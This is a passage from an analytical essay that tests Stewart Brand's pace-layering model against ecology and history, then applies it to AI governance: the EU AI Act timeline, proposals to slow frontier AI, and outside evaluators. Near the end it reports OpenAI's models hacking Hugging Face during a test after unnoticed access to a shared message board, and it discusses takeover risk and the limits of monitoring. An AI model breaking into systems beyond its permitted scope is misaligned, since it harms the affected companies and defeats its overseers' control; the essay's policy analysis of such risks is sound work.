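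Even in ecology, testing has been slow. *Panarchy* (2014), a review by Allen, Angeler and colleagues, including Holling, found that researchers still used the idea in a "primarily descriptive and abstract" way. *The adaptive cycle* (2019), by Sundstrom and Allen, argues that adaptive cycles are everywhere in complex systems, but acknowledges a "lack of empirical evidence" for them in real data and names only two exceptions.

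One of the exceptions is a study of plankton. In *Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle*, Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015) used samples from a coastal and an offshore station in the Baltic Sea, taken about every two weeks from March to August between 1994 and 2011. They predicted that the spring and summer blooms would be distinct communities, that each bloom would follow the same course every year, and that the species involved would gradually change. They report support for all three predictions.

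The support is uneven. Spring and summer differed very clearly, but the evidence for a repeated course was a statistical test that found no significant difference (p = 0.22), which does not show that the courses were alike. Spring blooms followed a regular path, but some summer ones zigzagged. Ecologists also knew long before panarchy that plankton communities replace one another with the seasons, so the older theory predicts much of this too. The study looked for cycles but did not test whether slow cycles control fast ones, which Brand's model requires.

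Later work has made the adaptive cycle easier to measure without really testing it. *Computing the adaptive cycle* (zu Castell and Schrenk, 2020) introduces a method that assumes the cycle exists and estimates a system's position in it. The paper applies the method to simulated genotypes and European economies, among other things.

In *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, Ammar, Puntila-Dodd and colleagues (2025) simulated the food web of the Finnish Archipelago Sea up to 2090, with 28 groups of organisms and 16 combinations of climate, pollution and fishing. They identified the reorganisation phase from shifts in the species mix and measures of the food web, then labelled the later phases according to the theory's description. Their coastal model also has no two-way connection with the larger Baltic, so it can't show how a small system and the larger one around it affect each other.

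*The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) reviews 112 studies and concludes that researchers have applied adaptive cycle theory haphazardly, with no agreed procedure to stop them from making their data fit the expected path. They mostly treat the theory as a framework and seldom as a set of hypotheses that could turn out false. Brand's examples are much more exposed to this problem, because each is only a sentence or two long, while the ecologists have decades of field data.

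### Resilience and complexity

Ecology supports part of Brand's account of resilience. Sundstrom and Allen cite robust evidence that large-scale features of an ecosystem, such as its total biomass, can stay stable while the mix of species within it fluctuates, sometimes chaotically. They also suggest that frequent small collapses protect the whole system. A burned patch of forest, for example, takes years to grow enough fuel to carry another fire.

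But the same theory includes conditions that Brand's slogans leave out. As a system matures, its parts become more connected, so a disturbance can spread more easily. The danger is greatest when the small cycles synchronize, leaving many parts vulnerable at once. How well a system withstands disturbances therefore depends on how tightly its parts connect and whether they are likely to fail together, as well as on its mixture of speeds.

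This is a problem for Brand's 2024 essay, where he says many people think global civilisation must be fragile because it is so complex, but argues that it is "robust, because it is so complex". Complexity alone doesn't show that a system is either robust or fragile, and ecologists have changed their minds about the connection more than once. *Ecosystem antifragility* reports that work in the 1930s identified complexity as a source of stability, but that by the 1960s and 1970s researchers had begun to discuss fragility and local instability.

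Brand's evidence is historical. He says regional civilisations die all the time, but civilisation as a human practice has continued without a gap since the first cities. I think this record, if accurate, supports a different conclusion.

When one region collapsed, others that had few ties to it carried on farming, writing and building cities. A single global economy has fewer separate parts to fall back on. Brand says it can't yet deal with the climate.

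Brand also reasons mainly from survivors. He wrote in the original chapter that "All durable dynamic systems have this sort of structure". Even if that were true, it would be weak evidence that the structure makes systems durable, because the systems that failed may have had it too. The Akkadians and the Minoans also had merchants, buildings, rulers and gods. No historian could have recorded a collapse that left no historians, so people would see an unbroken record however lucky they had been to survive.

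A fairer test would include societies that collapsed alongside ones that lasted. Researchers who didn't know each society's outcome would rate how well its layers worked together, using only evidence from before that outcome. If the ratings didn't predict which societies survived, that would be strong evidence against Brand's model.

### The fall of the Akkadian empire

Brand's clearest example of nature destroying the layers above it is the Akkadian empire of Mesopotamia, which he says a drought "wiped out". The drought theory comes from the Yale archaeologist Harvey Weiss and his colleagues. The Water Education Foundation's *Did a mega drought topple empires 4,200 years ago?* reports that they found signs of the drought in the early 1990s.

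Some later evidence fits Brand's account. Northumbria University's *How climate change caused the world's first ever empire to collapse* describes a record from stalagmites in Gol-e-Zard cave, where extra magnesium indicates desert dust and therefore dry conditions. The record shows one drought that began 4,510 years ago and lasted 110 years, and another that began 4,260 years ago and lasted 290 years. The second coincides with the empire's fall, but the first ended before the empire began, according to Brand's dates.

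Other evidence doesn't fit so well. Archeowieści's *Rapid change of climate did not cause the fall of the Akkadian Empire* reports a chemical analysis of human bones from north-eastern Syria. The researchers found none of the changes in the local economy that a long drought should have caused, and concluded that local societies came through in good condition.

*Collapse and continuity* covers a wider area, the northern Fertile Crescent, and finds real decline. The number of rural sites and the estimated population fell quickly, while towns shrank more gradually. Archaeologists can't use these data to date the end of Akkadian control there, because they have no pottery that clearly marks an Akkadian presence. The data do suggest that the society of the time was already more vulnerable than earlier ones, so that even a small outside change could have had large effects.

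Researchers still widely accept that the dry period occurred. *Stress indicators in past Mesopotamian populations from the Hamrin Basin* (2025) treats three centuries of cold and drought as established. But *Is the 4.2-ka event visible in speleothem records from southwest Asia?* (Paine, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) has reopened the question of whether cave deposits in the region show it at all. *Beyond megadrought and collapse in the Northern Levant* also cautions that two events that happened at roughly the same time need not be cause and effect. Drought may well have contributed to the empire's fall, but Brand's "wiped out" is more than the evidence supports.

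Nature can also act much faster than its place in the diagram suggests. *Severe multi-year drought coincident with Hittite collapse around 1198–1196 bc* links the end of another empire to a drought of about three years, a pace the model assigns to commerce. Sterling says that nature can change as suddenly as any other layer, and points to the mass extinctions. Brand's 2024 essay describes a beneficial change, when the climate "suddenly settled down" about 10,000 years ago and made farming possible.

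So nature belongs at the bottom because everything else depends on it, not because it always moves slowly. This weakens Brand's account of how societies survive shocks. He expects the fast layers to absorb a disturbance while the slow ones carry on. But a drought starts in nature, the slowest layer, and Sterling says such changes mostly spread upwards. Merchants can import grain and families can move, but only if there are reserves, roads and somewhere safe to go. The collapse around the time of the Hittites was widespread but "by no means universal", which suggests what people had built beforehand made a difference.

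### From description to advice

The later addition of "healthy" to the diagram's caption made Brand's advice more visible, but he had already written in 1999 that in a "healthy society" each level is allowed to operate at its own pace. The 2018 version of that sentence has "durable" instead, which is easier to test because anyone can check how long a society lasted, while health is a judgement. If keeping each layer to its own pace is part of what Brand means by health, the 1999 sentence is true by definition.

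To get from "governance changes slowly" to "governance should change slowly", Brand needs to show that the usual pace is good. Others have drawn the opposite lesson from the same observation. Olsen (2008), in a lecture on political institutions, noted that reformers had spent three decades citing the lag between institutions and technology as a reason to overhaul the public sector.

The journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argued forcefully against slow government at a Long Now event, in conversation with the writer Michael Pollan. "We have chosen slowness," Klein says in the published version, *Speed is a choice* (Klein and Thompson, 2025). Americans got their Medicare cards a year after Congress created the programme in the 1960s, but the Affordable Care Act took four years to deliver. Congress set aside $42 billion for rural broadband in 2021, and the money then had to pass through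 a fourteen-stage process. Klein thinks such delay damages democracy, because voters have no reason to reward a policy if they can't feel its results within one electoral cycle.

Thompson presents the slowness as an example of how one generation's solutions can cause problems for the next. In the mid-twentieth century, America grew quickly and became heavily polluted, and Congress responded with environmental laws. Some, such as the Clean Air Act, limited pollution, but others set procedures that opponents learned to use to delay almost anything, including solar farms and dense housing.

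Their examples are selective because they focus on fast projects that succeeded, and building fast partly caused the dirty air Thompson describes. But the examples still show that governance has no single natural pace, because the same national government took one year in one period and four in another for similar programmes.

Klein's argument conflicts with Brand's only in part. Brand's warning about the French and Russian revolutions concerns sudden changes to the rules, while Klein mostly talks about how long governments take to deliver something under them. A country could keep its constitution for centuries and still lay cable in two years. The Long Now Foundation evidently saw no contradiction, and in *Abundance*, its notes to the podcast of the talk, it found "much to appreciate" in the call for speed. But some disagreement remains, because the fourteen stages Klein wants to get rid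 of are also rules.

Roland gives a better reason for caution than Brand's appeal to each layer's own pace. He argues that governments should experiment, move gradually and avoid changes they can't reverse, because people understand so little about how norms and political institutions interact. China, for example, tried breaking up collective farms in some provinces before extending the change to the rest. This argument supports moving slowly where mistakes would be permanent, but not keeping a delay merely because it has become customary.

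Williamson's standard for deciding particular cases is that critics of an existing arrangement must describe a feasible alternative that would bring a net gain after counting the cost of putting it in place, rather than condemn the arrangement for falling short of an ideal. By that standard, Klein would have to show that a shorter broadband process would still catch serious mistakes, and a defender of the fourteen stages would have to say which mistakes they prevent. The limits in the Clean Air Act would need a separate assessment, even though Brand's diagram puts them in the same layer as the broadband process.

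## Pace layering applied to AI and its governance

Brand briefly applied the model to runaway technology. Near the end of the 2018 version of the chapter, which the Long Now Foundation hosts, he tells readers not to fear that a self-reinforcing process such as the Singularity will crash the whole system, because "Such disruption can usually be isolated and absorbed". He gives no example of a society containing a runaway process this way.

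The claim depends on three assumptions. The disruption has to begin in a fast layer, so that slower ones can contain it. The slower layers need time to respond before the damage becomes permanent. And some layers have to keep their usual pace, because if they all speed up together, none is left to slow the others down. Brand also hedges with "usually", so the claim could hold even if a society absorbed nine such shocks and collapsed at the tenth.

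Brand's 2024 essay for Long Now, adapted from a talk he gave in November 2023, includes AI in a list of public worries that runs from over-population and the Y2K bug to under-population. He writes that most are serious, but that it is an exaggeration to say any of them will "certainly" end civilisation. That claim is easy to accept, but it rules out very little. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a 2026 survey of the debate over slowing AI, quotes Drake Thomas, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at something like 40% and calls the number very approximate. The estimate may be far too high, but Brand's objection to certainty doesn't help readers judge whether it is.

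Brand's view gets better support from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thinks the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises his argument that a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before it can learn from its failures, which takes time, and that people may not want to be guinea pigs while it learns. In Brand's terms, commerce can move only as fast as the people and roads it depends on allow.

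The limit is weaker where a computer can check the results. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom *The Pacing of the Frontier* also quotes, says progress has been fastest in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where it is clear whether a proof or a break-in works. He thinks several American companies are close to automating the whole of AI research. Much of that work happens inside the companies, where a reluctant public can't slow it down.

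### Whether AI speeds up everything at once

The most direct challenge to Brand's model is *Attention is All You Need*, by the pseudonymous writer deepfates (2026), published in the annual journal of Brand's own foundation. It argues that AI "accelerates all the pace layers at once". Earlier technologies spread gradually through society, but AI systems can act on every part of it directly because they already speak human languages, navigate bureaucracies and coordinate with people. This argument contradicts Brand's assumption that some layers keep their usual pace, and casts doubt on the assumption that disruption starts at the top and works down.

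The essay opens with a funeral that deepfates and friends held in San Francisco in 2025 for Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had just retired. It was partly a prank, but some mourners were sincere. The episode arguably fits Brand's model better than it fits the essay's thesis. People in the fashion layer reacted within days to a company's product decision, and they used the funeral, one of the oldest forms in culture, to do it.

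"All the layers at once" is too strong as a general claim. AI can help a parliament draft a bill, but members still have to agree on it, and no language model makes soil form faster. The inference is also flawed, because if every layer went ten times faster, their relative speeds would stay the same, and governance would be no further behind commerce than before. The worrying case is uneven acceleration, in which software speeds up a hundredfold, legislation perhaps twofold and forests not at all. To make that case, deepfates needs to claim only that the fast layers speed up more than the slow ones.

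### Layers within the AI industry

Drew Breunig (2026), in *When a sector goes too fast, it loses support*, drew a fourteen-layer version of the diagram for AI after ten days of industry conferences. Prompts are at the top and change in days, followed by tools, apps, synthetic data (training text that models generate) and the models themselves. Further down are chip design, the organisations that adopt AI, governance and universities. Data centres, energy production and the stock of human writing are at the bottom, where change takes decades.

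Breunig puts data centres below governance, whereas Brand puts infrastructure above it. Sterling's list, with its Russian pipelines, has the same order as Breunig's.

Breunig uses the diagram to explain why so many people object to new data centres. A data centre would normally take long enough to propose and build that it belongs in a layer that changes over decades. Investors are now pushing them through in years, faster than the organisations, governments and universities around them can adjust or energy companies can comfortably supply them. Breunig compares the result to an earthquake.

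This is plausible, and it resembles Brand's warning about commerce forcing its pace on nature. But people also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and they might object just as much to one that took twenty years to build. Another cause Breunig mentions is that people outside the San Francisco AI world wonder why anyone needs the buildings. Comparing local opposition to fast and slow projects of similar size would help separate these explanations.

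His more original point is that companies have essentially used up the existing stock of human writing: "We're not going to get another internet". Recent progress has therefore come from synthetic data and from examples written by hired experts. This looks like Brand's overfished sea, except that training on a book doesn't destroy it, though training the next model on the same book brings little further improvement.

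### Workplaces and wellbeing

The management scholars Matthew Beane and Paul Leonardi apply pace layering on a smaller scale, to organisations, in a 2022 article in the *Journal of Management Studies*. They divide an organisation into field, strategy, symbols, infrastructure, structure and tools. They argue that these layers change at different speeds, and that managing the friction between them takes new kinds of coordination as intelligent technologies spread. A hypothetical hospital could install an AI system for reading scans in a month, but rewriting job descriptions might take a year, and changing the profession's idea of what a radiologist does might take a generation. In the meantime, someone would have to make the new system work under the old job descriptions. The article's title calls pace layering a "metaphor", which is a more modest claim than Brand makes for it.

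Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024), in *Positive AI*, apply Brand's model to a measurement problem. They want companies to design AI systems that improve people's wellbeing. Life satisfaction barely changes from week to week, while a recommendation algorithm adjusts continually. The algorithm therefore learns from signals that arrive quickly, which mostly reflect momentary pleasure. When someone watches one more episode, the system records a success, even if the viewer regrets it the next morning. Managers who report results every quarter have the same problem, and may disband a wellbeing team before its work could have shown any effect.

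Van der Maden and colleagues propose adding a layer of measurement between the two speeds. Netflix, for example, could ask viewers how their habits affect their sleep and long-term goals, and use the answers to adjust what it recommends. This would be better than counting hours watched, but it only works if the quick answers predict long-term wellbeing, and *Positive AI* doesn't show that they do. It also describes the research connecting behaviour with self-reported wellbeing as limited and inconclusive, so a company would have to follow the same people for years to find out whether its measure works.

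### The pacing problem

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the gap between the speed of a technology and the speed of the law and institutions meant to govern it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, illustrates it with *The Lord of the Rings*. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. Meanwhile, AI models that could hardly manage one sensible line of code four years earlier now produce most of what the leading AI companies program. (In the novel the trees deliberate for three days and then wreck the enemy's fortress, which would suit Brand rather well.)

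People who write about the pacing problem usually treat the lag between technology and its governance as a fault to repair. Brand thinks some lag is healthy because he sees slow change as the "job" of government and custom. He doesn't say how much lag is too much, which a government needs to know.

The European Union's AI Act allows a rough comparison.

| Date | The AI Act | Some models released since the previous date |
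|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | (GPT-3 had come out in 2020) |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force | Claude 3, GPT-4o |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | o1, DeepSeek R1 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | GPT-5, Claude Fable 5 |
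| December 2026 | Bloomberg reports planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The delay did some good, which fits Brand's view of how slow layers should behave. The 2021 proposal mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use. Lawmakers worked out the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, as people were learning from ChatGPT how many uses a single model could have. A law that took effect in 2022 would have missed much of what mattered.

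The delay also left the Commission unable, for most of those years, to make a general-purpose AI developer do anything under the act. Since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported that month, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Writing the rules was the slow part. It took sixty-three months to get from the proposal to those powers, but only about five months passed between July, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and the report that the Commission was preparing to investigate.

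A lag matters more when the technology is growing faster. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, then over a lag of *L* months it grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With one doubling a year, it grows about 38 times in sixty-three months. With a doubling every six months, it grows more than 1,400 times over the same lag. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor, so a delay that is only awkward at one speed can make a law irrelevant at a faster one. These figures are only an illustration, since no single number captures what AI can do, but they show why slower governance isn't acceptable as a general rule.

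If the gap between the fast and slow layers is too wide, a society can slow the fast ones, speed up the slow ones or strengthen whatever lies between them. All three fit Brand's model, so people have to choose among them on other grounds.

### Slowing the fast layers

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. The letter's use of the word "pace" is not evidence that the signatories drew on Brand, whereas deepfates, Breunig, Beane and Leonardi, and van der Maden and colleagues all openly build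 on his work.

Pacing differs from a pause, which would stop development altogether. Dean Ball, one of the signatories, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". The aim is to avoid a sudden jump once AI systems do most AI research. In a September essay, Amodei went further and called for companies to slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (quoted in rahulxyz, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in a public reply, which Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*.

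Hammond points out that human delays used to leave automatic "buffers" between one AI model and the next, which gave researchers time to test the new model and everyone else time to adapt. If AI research runs itself, those buffers will disappear, so he wants companies and governments to create artificial ones. The buffers resemble the time that slow layers have to respond in Brand's second assumption, but Hammond expects that time to run out unless people act to preserve it. Among the arguments for slowing down, the AI researcher's blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) comes closest to Brand's when it argues that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile.

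In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then have to move computing power from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's worked example, the share used for improving capabilities falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would need to use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

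The best argument against slowing down is that it would delay AI's benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and many people would die if that took a year longer. Supporters of pacing answer that it might not delay the benefits much. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) is subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". That is more a hope than a finding, although a serious accident could certainly set the industry back by more than a year.

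Many people also worry that China would overtake the United States if American progress slowed. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese companies would then have less to copy. Both replies depend on America keeping its advantage in chips.

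I find the doubts about who would do the pacing harder to answer. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but points out that extra time would also benefit them strategically. And rahulxyz complains that the companies kept releasing more capable models after agreeing that they should slow down. These doubts suggest that companies would abandon voluntary pacing whenever it became expensive, though they don't show that pacing itself is a bad idea.

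### Quickening the slow layers

A government could instead try to keep up, for example by revising its AI policy every six months. Hammond estimates that a recent large step in capability, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6, took three to six months, so each version of the policy would be in force for only one or two such steps. Officials could drop rules that no longer made sense and wouldn't have to predict the technology five years ahead. They could also act on a new danger without waiting for the next big law.

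But rules have to stay the same long enough for people to follow them. A company that dislikes a six-month rule can wait for the next one, and large companies can afford to lobby at every revision while small ones can't. Courts would hardly have begun to interpret a rule before it changed. Roland's point that laws need public acceptance applies here too.

Even revising every six months might not be fast enough. Hammond expects that once AI research is fully automated, a step of that size could come every 24 hours, or about 180 times between revisions. His forecast may well be wrong, since it partly relies on a straight-line extrapolation from the dates of recent releases. But a government that responds to acceleration only by revising faster will probably still fall behind.

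Legislators can get some of the benefit by changing different parts of the law at different speeds. The AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can amend that threshold without reopening the whole law. Brand admired something similar in buildings, where owners can replace the wiring without touching the structure.

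Preparing rules early may matter more than revising them often. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to control the speed of AI eventually, but says that "no one knows what that means" in practice. He warns that if nobody works out the mechanisms beforehand, policymakers will choose a flawed one. Senator Bernie Sanders has already told the heads of three AI companies that the Senate will act if they don't pause. A law that Congress wrote in a few weeks after a disaster would be the kind of sudden change in governance that Brand feared.

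### Strengthening the layers between

Standards bodies, auditors and outside evaluators can work faster than a legislature and more steadily than a company with a product to launch. Hammond proposes an industry consortium with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. It would share safety practices, set standards, collect incident reports and fund an independent organisation to test models. It would also enforce coordinated delays to slow development.

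Amodei and Altman have both promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. This access would let evaluators examine a model before the public depends on it. They could also tell legislators what is happening inside the companies, which legislators otherwise learn from press releases and accidents. The charities in Brand's preservation example were similar intermediaries between the public and the government.

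Evaluators can fall behind as well. According to Hammond, METR, an independent group that tests AI models, could not measure how long models can work on their own beyond about 13 hours because its tests were too short to find the models' limits. In a worse case in summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company discovered only afterward that the models had had access to a shared message board during months of training. An annual audit would probably have missed that. Auditors would need to watch training as it happened, with enough staff and computing power to understand what they saw.

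Outside evaluators would also need somebody to act on what they found. Amodei compares METR's monitoring of Anthropic to the supervision of banks, but Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who depends on a company's permission can do little more than publish a warning. The European Commission can now fine a developer or restrict its model, so an outside evaluator's evidence could have consequences in Europe. The planned investigations may be an early test, though The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers the companies' own testing.
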